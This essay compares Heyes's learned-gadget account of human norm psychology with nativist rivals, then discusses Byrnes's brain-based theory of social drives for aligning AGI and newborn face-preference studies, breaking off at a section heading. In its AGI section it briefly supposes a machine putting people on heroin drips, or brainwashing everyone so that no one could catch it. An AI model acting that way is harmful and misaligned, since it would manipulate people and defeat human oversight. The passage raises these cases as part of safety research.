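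### Shared intentions, learning biases and tribes

Tomasello proposes that humans inherit an ability to share intentions and perceptions with others. This ability is not specific to norms, but it is a much richer inheritance than Heyes allows, and she calls the proposal a "third way" between her view and an innate norm psychology. It would add to the kit a basis for doing things together. For example, a child who can share the intention to build a tower might treat a playmate who walks off halfway as having let them both down, and this reaction is closer to a norm than missing a smile is.

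Heyes admires the research behind this theory but doubts that it supports the theory over its rivals. She says the researchers typically predict that children will do something in one situation and not in another, observe this, and count it as confirmation, but seldom name a rival theory that predicts the reverse. Her complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is false, and it also applies to her own account. She says her article is meant to make tests between the theories possible, not to show that the gadget account is right.

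The philosopher Peter Carruthers would add more specific traits. In *Innateness in Mind*, he tries to build the strongest scientific case for innate knowledge, and he leaves most opposing arguments to other books. He uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". Besides faculties for language and mindreading, he discusses inherited biases in learning from others and emotional learning mechanisms that let people quickly acquire their culture's values. Suppose a boy hears his older cousins talk with revulsion about eating dog. With such a mechanism, he might share their revulsion after one or two conversations, whereas ordinary reward learning could take many rounds of smiles and frowns.

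The "tribal" part of Carruthers's proposal is that people may inherit a disposition to stereotype social groups, together with tribal motives that are both positive and negative. Apart from wanting approval, a child with such motives could keep her group's norms because they are the customs of her own people. The motives would also have harmful effects, and Carruthers mentions the suggestion that they make conflict between groups almost inevitable.

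Two of Heyes's commentators urged her to include thinking about groups in her theory as another likely gadget. Heyes welcomed the idea but said her theory would hold even if genes strongly predisposed people to think about groups in particular ways. That is true of her theory of how people come to think in rules. But if people do inherit tribal motives, her starter kit is missing some drives that strongly affect how people treat one another.

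Carruthers sums up human nature as "culture-enabling nature", a phrase that would suit Heyes's starter kit almost as well. He also stresses that an innate trait need not be fixed. Bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, for example, but people can learn to enjoy them. An inherited dislike of going against the group could work the same way, with a starting strength that upbringing later raises or lowers.

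### Four kinds of evidence

Carruthers partly answers Heyes's complaint that nobody has explained why universality, importance, early development and intrinsic motivation should point to genes. He infers that knowledge is innate when selection would probably have favoured it, when it develops reliably in a wide range of conditions, and when it appears early in infancy with little or no opportunity for learning. Learned knowledge might meet one of these criteria by accident, but it is less likely to meet all three.

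Every society has norms, and Sripada and Stich find that they cluster around certain themes while the details vary enormously. Most societies restrict violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of bravado in fighting. Almost all societies forbid sex within the nuclear family, yet brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt. This is roughly what one would expect if people inherited the psychological machinery for norms and learned their content.

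It is also what one would expect if people with similar minds had faced similar problems, which is how Heyes explains it. She adds that norms matter more in some societies than in others. India and Japan have many strict norms and little tolerance of deviance, while the Netherlands and Ukraine have fewer norms and enforce them less. She grants that this variation doesn't rule out an innate norm psychology, and that nobody has said how much variation would rule it out.

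A better argument from universality concerns individuals. Sripada and Stich point out that there is no human group in which some people reliably acquire the local norms while many others fail to. Reading, by contrast, takes years of instruction, and dyslexic children struggle with it even then. But Gerrans (2023), reviewing Heyes's 2018 book in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, notes that the brain's reading circuits also develop reliably in literate societies, because those societies supply what a child needs. Every society supplies norms, and if ordinary reward learning is enough for early compliance, as Heyes thinks, nearly everyone should learn to comply. Reliable compliance is therefore weak evidence for either side. It would be stronger evidence of an inherited psychology if people everywhere came to reason about norms in the same way, however much the adults around them talked about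 rules.

The importance of norms adds little on its own to the case for an inherited psychology of norms. Heyes accepts that norms about food, sex and status affect how many children people have, and that selection could therefore have favoured some genetic change that helps people handle norms. She denies only that the change had to be large or specialised. Chudek and Henrich give the fullest account of why the change would have been useful, but they don't settle how large it was.

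Heyes drew another possible argument from a comment by Sterelny. If cultural selection is generally worse than genetic selection at producing well-adapted ways of thinking, then the fact that people think about norms effectively would be some evidence for a genetic basis. She doubts that anyone could make this argument work, but concedes that her poverty-wealth test would need an extra part if they did.

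The evidence from early development looks stronger. Sripada and Stich report that children between three and five can tell normative rules from other social rules, and that three- and four-year-olds reason substantially better about what a rule requires than about similar problems that don't involve a rule. By the age of seven, children in Hyde Park, Illinois, and in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar already showed most of the moral differences found between adults in the two places. A study of fairness and cooperation in 15 small-scale societies found a similar pattern by the age of nine.

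The comparisons between societies show how much children have learned by seven or nine, and both sides expect them to have learned a lot. The early skill with rules is harder for Heyes to explain, because she thinks explicit reasoning about norms is learned from other people and develops slowly. She could reply that adults spend much of the day telling small children what they may and may not do, so children get more practice at this kind of problem than at any other. She does cite evidence that adults teach infants to share and help, and that children learn both through play.

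Nativists need a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument here, but Sripada and Stich never made one about norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other theorists have made one by comparing moral rules with grammar. They argue that children hear too little to learn the moral rules they end up with unless they already have some of the structure.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have answered the argument from grammar with models in which a rational, general-purpose learner acquires quite subtle features of morality, such as the tendency to read a rule as forbidding an act, not an outcome. Heyes takes this as support for her view, but she also notes that the learner starts with inherited concepts of agent, intention and cause. Her starter kit doesn't contain those concepts. So even if the argument from grammar doesn't show that children inherit anything specific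 to norms, it could still show that her kit is too small.

The evidence for intrinsic motivation comes largely from games. In a one-off, anonymous prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet people routinely cooperate. Sripada and Stich claim only that norms give people a motive to comply beyond what self-interest would predict, not that people always comply. Heyes replies that people may misjudge the situation, because in ordinary life they usually meet the same people again. Or they may have learned the motive, as she thinks Victorian children learned to enjoy standing up.

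The two accounts differ on when the motive to follow a norm should appear. In Sripada and Stich's model, someone who has just accepted a new norm should feel some pull to follow it at once, even in private. On Heyes's account, a small child's motive grows with experience of approval. An older child might feel guilty about breaking a new rule straight away, but only because she had already learned guilt from adults. The clearest test would therefore be to teach very young children a norm that had never brought them approval.

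In one experiment that Heyes cites, people gave more in economic games if they had lived with institutions that effectively punish ungenerous behaviour, or had met such institutions in the laboratory. They were no more likely to punish other players who didn't give. If the institutions had put a norm of giving into the database, that norm should have motivated people both to give and to punish. A nativist could answer that these people never adopted the norm and had only got into the habit of avoiding penalties. If that is right, generous behaviour in games is not good evidence of a stored norm.

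### Paying to punish

According to Sripada and Stich, the most powerful evidence that people want to punish norm-breakers for its own sake comes from experimental economics. They describe an experiment published in 2002 by Fehr and Gächter, in which 240 people played an investment game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a group project. For every unit invested, each member got back 0.4 units. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, and if nobody invested, each kept 20. If one player kept his money while the other three invested all of theirs, he ended with 44 and they ended with 24 each.

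In one version of the game, players could pay one unit to take three away from someone else. If the three investors each spent two units on the free-rider, he would end with 26 units instead of 44, less than the 32 he could have had by investing. But the experimenters kept everyone anonymous and changed the groups after each of the six rounds, so a punisher gained nothing if the free-rider reformed, and nobody could earn a reputation for being tough. Even so, 84.3% of the players punished at least once, and 34.3% punished five or more times.

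In other games, people paid to punish someone who had cheated a stranger. Heyes cites an experiment in which adults paid to punish even when they believed the target would never find out about it. Since hidden punishment can't teach anyone a lesson, she agrees that people sometimes want to punish for its own sake.

She disputes that this motive is special to humans or to norms. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight and come to prefer places where they have fought before, which suggests that they enjoy fighting. She also argues that games exaggerate how much people punish on behalf of others. Players may want to please or impress the experimenter, who is always watching in a laboratory. Studies in more natural settings in Western countries found that bystanders rarely paid to punish when no one was watching. Ethnographers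 report that people in small-scale societies rarely do so either, unless someone has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

Sripada and Stich had already allowed for some of this, writing that a motive to punish makes punishment more likely but does not always produce it, because people may have other reasons to hold back. A bystander who confronts a thief in the street might get hurt, while a player in an anonymous game risks only a little money. Low rates of punishment in the street could therefore reflect the danger rather than a lack of desire to punish. People also have safer ways to punish, such as gossip, criticism and ostracism, which exist in every known society and which a count of risky confrontations would miss.

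Heyes's explanation of the games also has a gap. Players would punish to impress the experimenter only if they thought she approved of punishing cheats, and that belief is itself about a norm. The animal examples include no clear counterpart to anger on behalf of a stranger. A hamster that enjoys fighting doesn't choose opponents who have broken a rule, and a chimpanzee that attacks a thief is defending its own food. Yet the field studies find that people rarely punish on a stranger's behalf. This doesn't show that they lack an inherited urge to do so, but it makes a strong urge harder to believe in.

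### Why a gadget might have become an instinct

One objection to Heyes is that even if people first came to think about norms in the way she describes, the skill could not have remained entirely learned. Heyes attributes versions of this objection to Del Giudice, to Dor and colleagues, and to Turner and Walmsley. Suppose that thinking in norms was at first entirely a matter of upbringing. Some children would have needed slightly less teaching than others because of their genes. If the skill mattered for survival, those children would have left more descendants, and over many generations people would have come to need less and less teaching, until the skill developed with hardly any. This process is called genetic assimilation, and if it happened to norms, a skill that began as a cultural gadget is now an instinct.

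Heyes finds this plausible but thinks the opposite is plausible too. If children learned to think about norms cheaply and reliably from the people around them, a mutation that reduced the need for teaching would have brought little or no advantage. A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that a child without the mutation fails to learn the skill, *L* the share of her offspring that she loses by failing, and *k* the share that the time and effort of learning cost her. If the mutation removes both the risk and the effort, its advantage is about:

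*s* = *pL* + *k*

Suppose that learning takes little effort, so that *k* is close to 0, and that failing to learn halves the number of offspring. If one child in ten would fail without the mutation, *s* is 5%, and the mutation should spread quickly. If only one child in a thousand would fail, *s* is 0.05%, and a small population could easily lose the mutation by chance. Genetic assimilation could therefore explain why nearly everyone acquires norms, but so could upbringing that worked so well that genes had little left to improve.

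Since plausibility can't settle the matter, Heyes agrees with Turner and Walmsley about looking to research on prepared learning, in which animals learn some connections much more easily than others. For example, they readily learn to avoid a taste that came before sickness, or to fear a snake. Experiments on fruit flies bred over many generations suggest that such readiness is more likely to come from genetic assimilation than from ordinary genetic evolution. If assimilation commonly produced new kinds of learning, researchers should have found them in this research.

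On her reading of fifty years of this work, genes have changed what animals notice and what motivates them, as with snakes, but not how they draw inferences. Besides the evidence about how fears fade, she points out that instructions change a learned fear of snakes as easily as any other learned fear. She reaches a similar conclusion about taste aversion, imitation and language. A cognitive gadget is a way of drawing inferences, so she sees no sign that assimilation would have replaced it.

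### Whether the reply covers norms

None of the research in that review was about norms, so the reply is an argument by analogy. Heyes does cite a little direct evidence, a study in which learning what a group preferred relied on the same dopamine mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earned points. But a specialised mechanism for norms might deal only with what a group requires, not with what it prefers.

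Genes can also shape how an animal makes inferences. Carruthers describes the desert ant of the Sahara, which wanders until it finds food and then walks almost straight back to its nest. It keeps a running record of its directions, judged by the sun, and its distances, judged by its steps, and computes the way home from these. This specialised computation is hard to explain as learning by association. Heyes could reply that ants have had far longer to evolve it than humans have had norms. The dispute would then depend on when people began to think in norms, and estimates of that date differ by more than a million years.

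Her snake example is more compatible with her opponents' view than she acknowledges. The computations that produce fear may be general, but the bias in attention favours snakes over flowers, so genes did provide something specific to a particular danger. They could have done the same for norms without adding a new kind of reasoning. For example, they might have made an angry or contemptuous face more unpleasant than its consequences would justify, or made it uncomfortable to be the only one doing something differently. Either change would be a small adjustment to feelings that other animals may have, and would still push people towards keeping their group's norms. Chudek and Henrich's account of shame may need only this kind of adjustment.

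Heyes's kit already includes greater sensitivity to social rewards, so the disagreement would be about a few extra drives rather than a whole mechanism. To show that such a drive exists, researchers would have to show that disapproval hurts a child before she could have learned what usually follows it.

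## The view that an AGI's social drives must be specified in detail

Steven Byrnes thinks that people do inherit something of this kind, a wish to be liked and admired that nobody has to teach them. He wants an account of this wish that a programmer could use, which would state what triggers the pleasure of being liked in terms of signals that an AGI has. He has spent years trying to work this out for the human brain, because he expects an AGI to lack anything like kindness unless someone finds the answer and builds it in.

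### Two systems in one brain

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part must learn before it is useful. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90% of its volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem. Its output is random early in life, like an untrained neural network's, and becomes useful with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which follows genetically specified rules. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes an underfed animal hungry and rewards its cortex for getting food. The rules that produce reward are the innate drives, which together make up the brain's reward function.

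On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in roughly the same way, and squirrels end up burying nuts because the squirrel brainstem rewards it. Byrnes compares this to a program that gets good at chess or Go depending on which game its reward comes from. He says that some neuroscientists accept the idea that so much of the brain starts out blank, some reject it, and many have never considered it.

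He thinks an AGI would probably need some human-like drives to become intelligent. These include curiosity and a tendency to attend to people and speech, since a machine that was only curious might study the shapes of clouds forever. But he doesn't think it would need the drives behind altruism, guilt or a sense of fairness. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If he is right, developers would probably have to include the attention biases in Heyes's starter kit to get a capable machine, but they could leave out the social motivation without noticing any loss of ability.

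### The grounding problem

It is fairly easy to explain how a brain could reward eating cake. Taste signals reach the brainstem directly, so a fixed circuit can respond to sugar, and the Learning Subsystem can learn that bakeries and birthdays tend to come before sugar.

Approval is harder, as Byrnes explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised March 2025). Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics implying that she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts, so on his theory some fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem must have responded to it. But only a pattern of activity in his cortex represents the insult. Byrnes learned who Rita is, what politics is and how to take a hint during his lifetime, and the neurons that represent these things differ from person to person. So genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit.

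The brain could learn the connection only if some signal marked each answer as right or wrong. For example, a system that learns to recognise insults from examples needs something to label them as insults, and if the Steering Subsystem could already do that, the learning would be unnecessary. Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a thinking system connect to what they stand for. He admits that one could conclude that the cortex doesn't start out blank. If children inherit a faculty for mindreading, as Carruthers thinks, genes could attach a drive to it directly and much of the problem would disappear.

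Byrnes first considers an easier case, in which goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is normally their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. He supposes that a crude detector in a fixed visual area responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that during those hours its signal trains a predictor, a group of neurons that receives detailed visual input from the Learning Subsystem. The training could follow the same formula by which a child learns to expect smiles, with the detector's signal in place of the smile.

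With the learning rate, α, at 0.2, ten looks at the mother raise the predictor's response from 0 to about 0.89. After the sixteenth hour α drops to 0, which fixes the response permanently. The gosling now has a detector for its own mother's appearance. Genes specified the detector's output connection in advance, so a fixed circuit can use that output to reward the gosling for staying near her. Byrnes offers this example as practice in thinking about such algorithms and doesn't claim that goslings really work this way.

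### Reading someone else's feelings

A crude detector can recognize a face, but not what the person thinks of you. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives Byrnes's fullest account of a way around this, which uses the signals the Steering Subsystem already has for your own feelings.

People often wince when they see a man punched in the stomach. According to Byrnes, the idea of his stomach being punched shares some neurons with the idea of their own stomach being punched, and a predictor has learned to connect those neurons with wincing, so a weak version of the signal reaches the Steering Subsystem. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second and need not involve sympathy. For example, an envious woman registers her rival's happiness in the same way and feels worse.

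The brain also has to distinguish the other person's feeling from one's own. Byrnes proposes that fixed detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving switch on a signal that another human is there. Predictors extend this signal to people who are absent, just as someone afraid of spiders shudders when told there is one behind him.

The brain also controls what the predictors learn from. If a spider appears while a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, he shouldn't learn to fear her. The spider therefore seizes his attention, and the predictor learns only from what he is attending to. The human-presence signal instead draws his attention briefly away from his own body, so his cortex's model of bodily feelings settles on whatever fits the person in front of him.

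Suppose a clerk has a bullying boss called Zoe. One predictor learns from what he sees that Zoe's arrival makes him tense. A second predictor has learned only when he was attending to his own body, so it has learned the trivial association between the feeling of tension and being tense. When he looks at Zoe and she seems tense, the second predictor signals tension. Because the human-presence signal is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat that tension as hers.

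Byrnes then supposes that the other person's apparent pleasure becomes reward. Whether it counts as good or bad depends on whether she seems a friend or an enemy, and how much it counts depends on how important the encounter feels. He draws this as a diagram, but a simple product gives the idea:

*R* = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure, from −1 to 1, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *a*, from 0 to 1, is the momentary arousal the encounter causes. Suppose the clerk's boss and his neighbour both look displeased (*p* = −0.6) and he is mildly friendly with both (*f* = 0.5). If *a* is 0.9 for the boss and 0.3 for the neighbour, he gets −0.27 from the boss's displeasure and −0.09 from the neighbour's. If he came to see the boss as an enemy, with *f* = −0.5, her displeasure would give him +0.27. Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit".

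Byrnes thinks the circuit makes people want approval, even though nothing in the formula represents approval. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or calls out to you, and that person is almost always thinking about you at the time. So when another person's pleasure rewards you, they are usually pleased with you, and you learn to seek that. If he is right, the genes can produce this desire by supplying a detector for being looked at, without also supplying a concept of being liked.

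The same circuit could also produce quite different characters, depending on its settings. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would grow up caring more about being liked than about how others feel. These settings are hard to guess, and Byrnes has changed his mind about one of them. He used to think a person's approval is rewarding to the extent that you admire her, but now thinks the reward depends on how much is at stake in dealing with her.

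Byrnes is very confident about the grounding problem, the crude detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls the compassion / spite circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friend from enemy. The version of the paper he posted in May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its title.

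### From approval to norms

In later posts, Byrnes divides the circuit's effects on friendly relations into Sympathy Reward, the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward, the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy with you. He attributes norm-following mainly to Approval Reward. A girl whose friends and heroes value honesty will want to be honest, but with different friends she might want to be ruthless or good at skateboarding. Byrnes thinks thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they adopt the norms of people whose opinions matter to them.

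He explains enforcement in the same way. If the girl criticises a liar in front of friends who value honesty, they will associate her with honesty and think better of her. One reader objected that this works only if people already know that those who condemn lying tend to value honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, criticising a liar would not lead others to associate the critic with honesty, so nobody would start doing it.

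Byrnes answered with a two-step explanation. First, people can get angry at someone who thwarts them even without norms. If two sisters have to agree on dinner, one may get angry because the other's push for sushi makes pizza less likely. Second, people notice that anger at someone usually goes with disliking what she is doing, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to show that you value honesty. He concedes that he hasn't worked out how being thwarted turns a friend into an enemy. His account also fits adults better than toddlers, since a two-year-old who shouts at a puppet for playing a game wrongly is probably not thinking about her reputation. Heyes's explanations, unease at the unfamiliar and smiles from adults when the child objects, require much less thought from her.

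Byrnes offers an explanation of why people follow norms in private. The predictors in his theory respond to thoughts as well as sights, so imagining a friend's admiration brings a faint reward. He guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing, and that the result is what we call pride. In Heyes's account, guilt and shame also help people follow norms in private, but children acquire them by learning how adults interpret an uneasy feeling. Byrnes's explanation doesn't require adults to talk about guilt, so it would be favoured if children in a community that seldom discussed guilt felt it as often and as strongly as other children.

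### How specific the rewards are

Byrnes and Heyes use different terms but agree on several points. Both think that people learn the content of norms, and that genes supply neither a store of rules nor a mechanism for detecting them. Both also think that catching another person's feeling depends on learned associations. Byrnes thinks the inherited part is what the brain then does with that feeling.

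Even that might count as what Heyes calls a Small Ordinary adaptation, because Byrnes thinks rats may have the compassion half of the circuit. He cites an experiment in which rats freed restrained rats, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He grants there are simpler explanations, such as a built-in liking for the squeaks of a contented rat.

Heyes and Byrnes may differ over what exactly is rewarding. If "greater sensitivity to social rewards" means that babies enjoy smiles, Heyes needs only a crude smile detector and conditioned reinforcement, which would spread the pleasure to kind words and approving nods. Those are close to the parts of Byrnes's theory that he is surest of, and they would give her a modest solution to the grounding problem. But she would still lack a reward that depends on what the other person seems to feel. This might make little difference in a child, who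 would learn to discount false smiles because they seldom lead to hugs. It would matter much more in a powerful machine that valued the look of a smile, because the machine could satisfy itself with photographs.

Heyes's other description, a tendency to enjoy events that one's own actions predict or control, avoids the problem. The brain would only have to compare what the baby did with what happened next, without needing a concept of a person. But a baby with only this drive might enjoy a light switch as much as its father, if both responded reliably.

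Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the wish to be liked is innate. Children crave admiration from a very young age, often when it brings them nothing. He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He also thinks the wish exists in every culture but varies greatly within each one, and seems to be missing in some psychopaths. He would expect such variation in an innate drive, since sensitivity to pain also varies, but not in a useful learned habit, since nearly everyone learns to scratch with their fingernails.

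These reasons are weaker than they look. Heyes's objections to treating universality and early appearance as evidence of innateness apply here too, and a learned reward can easily persist after it stops being useful. Reading is learned, yet reading ability differs a great deal between people who went to the same schools, so differences of this kind don't show that a trait is innate.

In philosophy, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment from early in human history, and so started the transmission of norms. This could be true whether the appeal of approval is inherited or learned.

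### How many drives there are

Byrnes thinks the drives need careful specification, but he doesn't insist that there are many. In an online exchange with someone who expected only a few, he wrote that he had no strong opinion about how complex they are. He was open to one circuit producing pride, revenge and pleasure at a rival's misfortune, but he leaned against it, partly because he thinks eye contact and disgust have dedicated circuits. He also allowed that the two or three most important of hundreds of innate reactions might reproduce most of what matters. He has since traced compassion, status-seeking and norm-following to one circuit, though he still expects separate ones for play, loneliness and love.

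The other participant thought that most human emotions and values are learned on top of a smaller and simpler set of drives. He relied mainly on one general drive for control over the future, which researchers call empowerment. They measure it by how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. If a baby coos in half of all moments and her father answers every coo and is otherwise silent, her action carries one bit of information about his. If he makes noises at random, her action carries none. The baby Heyes describes, who enjoys making her father coo back, could have a drive like this.

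He believed that empowerment could explain play, the pursuit of status and why people learn the value of money so quickly. Byrnes thought the pursuit of status also required social instincts. But both agreed that altruism depends on some innate circuitry, and that someone could build a capable machine without that circuitry. A small general kit might therefore be enough to make a machine capable, but neither expected it to make the machine altruistic.

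Another reader used *Cognitive Gadgets* to challenge Byrnes's claim that people imitate others only because, at some level, they want to. Infants begin to understand that hidden objects still exist at around 8 to 12 months, and the reader suggested that they absorb this from adults who take it for granted. If children absorbed kindness in the same way, it might be sturdier than a habit that depends on reward. Byrnes replied that no one has raised a child among adults who doubt that objects persist, so it is hard to see what evidence could support this explanation. Newly hatched chicks that have never met another animal also behave as if hidden objects persist. He also argued that kindness can't be an unquestioned assumption, because everyone knows that they could be unkind.

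The reader mostly conceded, and the example was a poor one for Heyes's purposes anyway, because she too explains early sharing by reward. The reader's last suggestion, that culture might shape the drives themselves, deserves more attention. In Byrnes's theory, upbringing trains the predictors, so it influences which events bring reward even though the circuit itself is fixed.

### Evolved training signals

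In Asterisk magazine, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone treats social drives as one case of the general question of what a learning system should be trained to do. He says AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn from errors, but have paid much less attention to this question. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learning system tries to reduce), which train different parts of the cortex. He sees Byrnes's theory as a detailed version of this idea.

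Byrnes's best example is birdsong. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, and some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The song is learned but the urge to match it is built in, which is roughly the division he proposes for norms. Still, matching a remembered sound is much simpler than working out what a friend thinks of you.

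Marblestone also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That suggests evolution put a lot of detail there. But these regions also control breathing and body temperature, so the count can't show how much of the detail serves social life. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which supports the idea of many separate training signals.

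Other evidence he describes fits Heyes's view equally well. A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how a very simple bias can produce a useful social skill. The simulated infant starts with a detector for one thing making another move, uses it to learn what hands look like, and then learns where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to point at hands. Marblestone says that Byrnes's account of particular social instincts is far from proven, and that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

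### Copying the drives into a machine

Byrnes doesn't think designers should copy human social drives unchanged. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests leaving out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them. He has also worried that leaving these out could cause trouble, because on his theory a machine would read other people's feelings through its own. It might then need a little spite, perhaps only during training, to recognise spite in others.

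An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because it would simply want people to feel pleasure. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain it by making it care about people's own preferences and take pride in being honest. If its detectors for other humans are too narrow, the AGI may be indifferent to some people, and if they are too broad, it may use resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

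Byrnes also considers whether a desire for approval can restrain a machine that nobody could catch. A pessimist would say that people stay honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, and that a superintelligent machine could brainwash everyone into admiring it. An optimist would answer that people also act on how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes hadn't settled the question by the end of 2025, when he reviewed his work in *My AGI safety research*. His biggest concern about the approach was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed in a human society where no one is too powerful, and only while those conditions last.

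### Learning norms from data alone

All of this assumes that AGI will work like a brain. Marblestone notes that many AI researchers expect language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, to be enough for AGI if they are large and sophisticated. In that case, he says, Byrnes's theory offers little insight into safety. People constantly write about what others should and shouldn't do, so a model trained on their writing could learn their norms without having innate social drives, such as enjoying a smile.

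Byrnes would say that this confuses knowing norms with caring about them, since sociopaths know the norms but don't care. The distinction is less clear for a language model. A sociopath who knows that lying is wrong lies because he wants other things, but a model trained only to predict text has no separate drives that could conflict with what it has learned. It produces considerate replies wherever they are likely. Only experiments can show how reliably it would do so in unfamiliar situations or after further training with rewards.

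Byrnes guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI as he defines it, though he acknowledged at the end of 2025 that they were still improving. He also has an argument for his research that doesn't depend on this guess. Nobody knows which kind of algorithm will produce AGI, he says, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and far fewer are preparing for the brain-like kind.

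## Whether the parts of the kit are inherited and particular to humans

Heyes and Byrnes both start from newborns' preferences for looking at faces and listening to voices, which both attribute to genes. To test this, researchers need babies who have had little or no chance to learn these preferences. Heyes also holds that some parts of her kit are weaker or missing in other apes. Showing this requires comparable tests on humans and other apes, but for several parts of the kit she cites no such test on apes.

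### Faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving schematic face than to follow a blank or either of two versions with scrambled features. None of them had seen a real face before, so they can't have learned to like faces, which makes this very close to a pure case of poverty of the stimulus.

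Other researchers disputed the finding or ignored it. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, then repeated the experiment twice, the second time in a different maternity hospital, and the basic result held up. Both the arrangement of the features and some of their details seemed to affect how far babies followed a pattern in the first hour of life. Turati and colleagues (2002) found that most later work supported the result, though a 1999 study by Easterbrook and colleagues failed to reproduce the preference.

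Heyes also cites a 2017 study in which Reid and colleagues shone patterns of light through the abdomens of pregnant women. They reported that fetuses turned their heads more often towards three dots arranged like a face than towards the same dots upside down. Critics have disputed the study's methods. If the result is right, the preference doesn't depend on even a few minutes of experience after birth, but the 1975 experiment with babies had already come close to showing that.

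What the babies respond to is less clear. Newborns can see, according to Maurer, in *Visual Development*, only when something large and high in contrast is right in front of them, so faces might attract them merely as bold patterns. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss a theory of this kind, the linear systems model, which treats a picture as a sum of striped gratings, some coarse and some fine. Along a line running down the middle of the picture, the brightness at height *y* is:

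*I*(*y*) = *A*₀ + Σ *A*ₖ cos(2π*f*ₖ*y* + φₖ)

*A*₀ is the average brightness. For each grating, *f*ₖ is how fine its stripes are, *A*ₖ is their contrast and φₖ is where they fall. In the model, a newborn's preferences depend on the contrasts and not on where the stripes fall. Turning the picture upside down replaces *y* with −*y*, which reverses the sign of every φₖ and leaves every *A*ₖ unchanged. The same holds for the whole picture if its left and right halves match, as in a triangle of blobs. So the model predicts that newborns won't care which way up the triangle is, but Heyes cites evidence that they turn their heads for longer to track the upright one.

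The arrangement therefore matters, but perhaps only because it is top-heavy. Turati and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the crucial factor is having more features in the upper half than the lower, as a face does with two eyes above one mouth. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, had argued that infants are born with some information about the structure of faces. A preference for top-heavy patterns would be a much cruder inheritance, but it would draw infants to nearly the same things, because few other top-heavy objects come close to them and move. Heyes's theory is compatible with either account.

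Johnson and colleagues also saw the preference decline during the second month. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, a review, found that most studies with still pictures report no preference between one and three months. From about three and a half months until at least eleven, babies consistently prefer faces. The gap may be partly an artefact. In one study, two-month-olds did prefer faces when the pictures stayed up for 40 seconds or more, and very young babies vary so much in alertness that studies could miss a real preference.

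Morton and Johnson explain the change by a second mechanism, which learns what people look like and doesn't influence where babies look until they are two months old. Heyes thinks the newborn's bias gives babies experience, which general learning uses to build narrower preferences, such as one for human over other primate faces at three months. Two of her commentators, Iannetti and Vallortigara, pointed to a brain response to upright face-like patterns that weakens within days of birth, and Heyes replied that a bias can start a process and fade before the process ends. That is true, but a preference could also disappear and come back because a second inherited mechanism matured on its own schedule.

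Evidence from birds makes it harder to believe Heyes's claim that other primates lack an inborn preference for faces. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, 13 human newborns spent 78% of their looking time on a human face, where no preference would have given 50%. Of 40 domestic chicks, 29 went first to the human face and 11 to a patch of visual noise, and the chicks spent 71% of the time near the face. Chickens are unlikely to inherit a specific interest in human faces, so the chicks were probably responding to some simple feature that many animals' faces share, and a bias that simple could be very old.

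*Preference for facial averageness* (Damon et al., 2017) also presents evidence for a common mechanism in human and macaque infants, although a preference for average-looking faces is narrower than a preference for faces over other things. If newborn apes share the general bias toward faces, children still inherit it, but it explains none of the difference between a child and a chimpanzee.

### Voices, and making things happen

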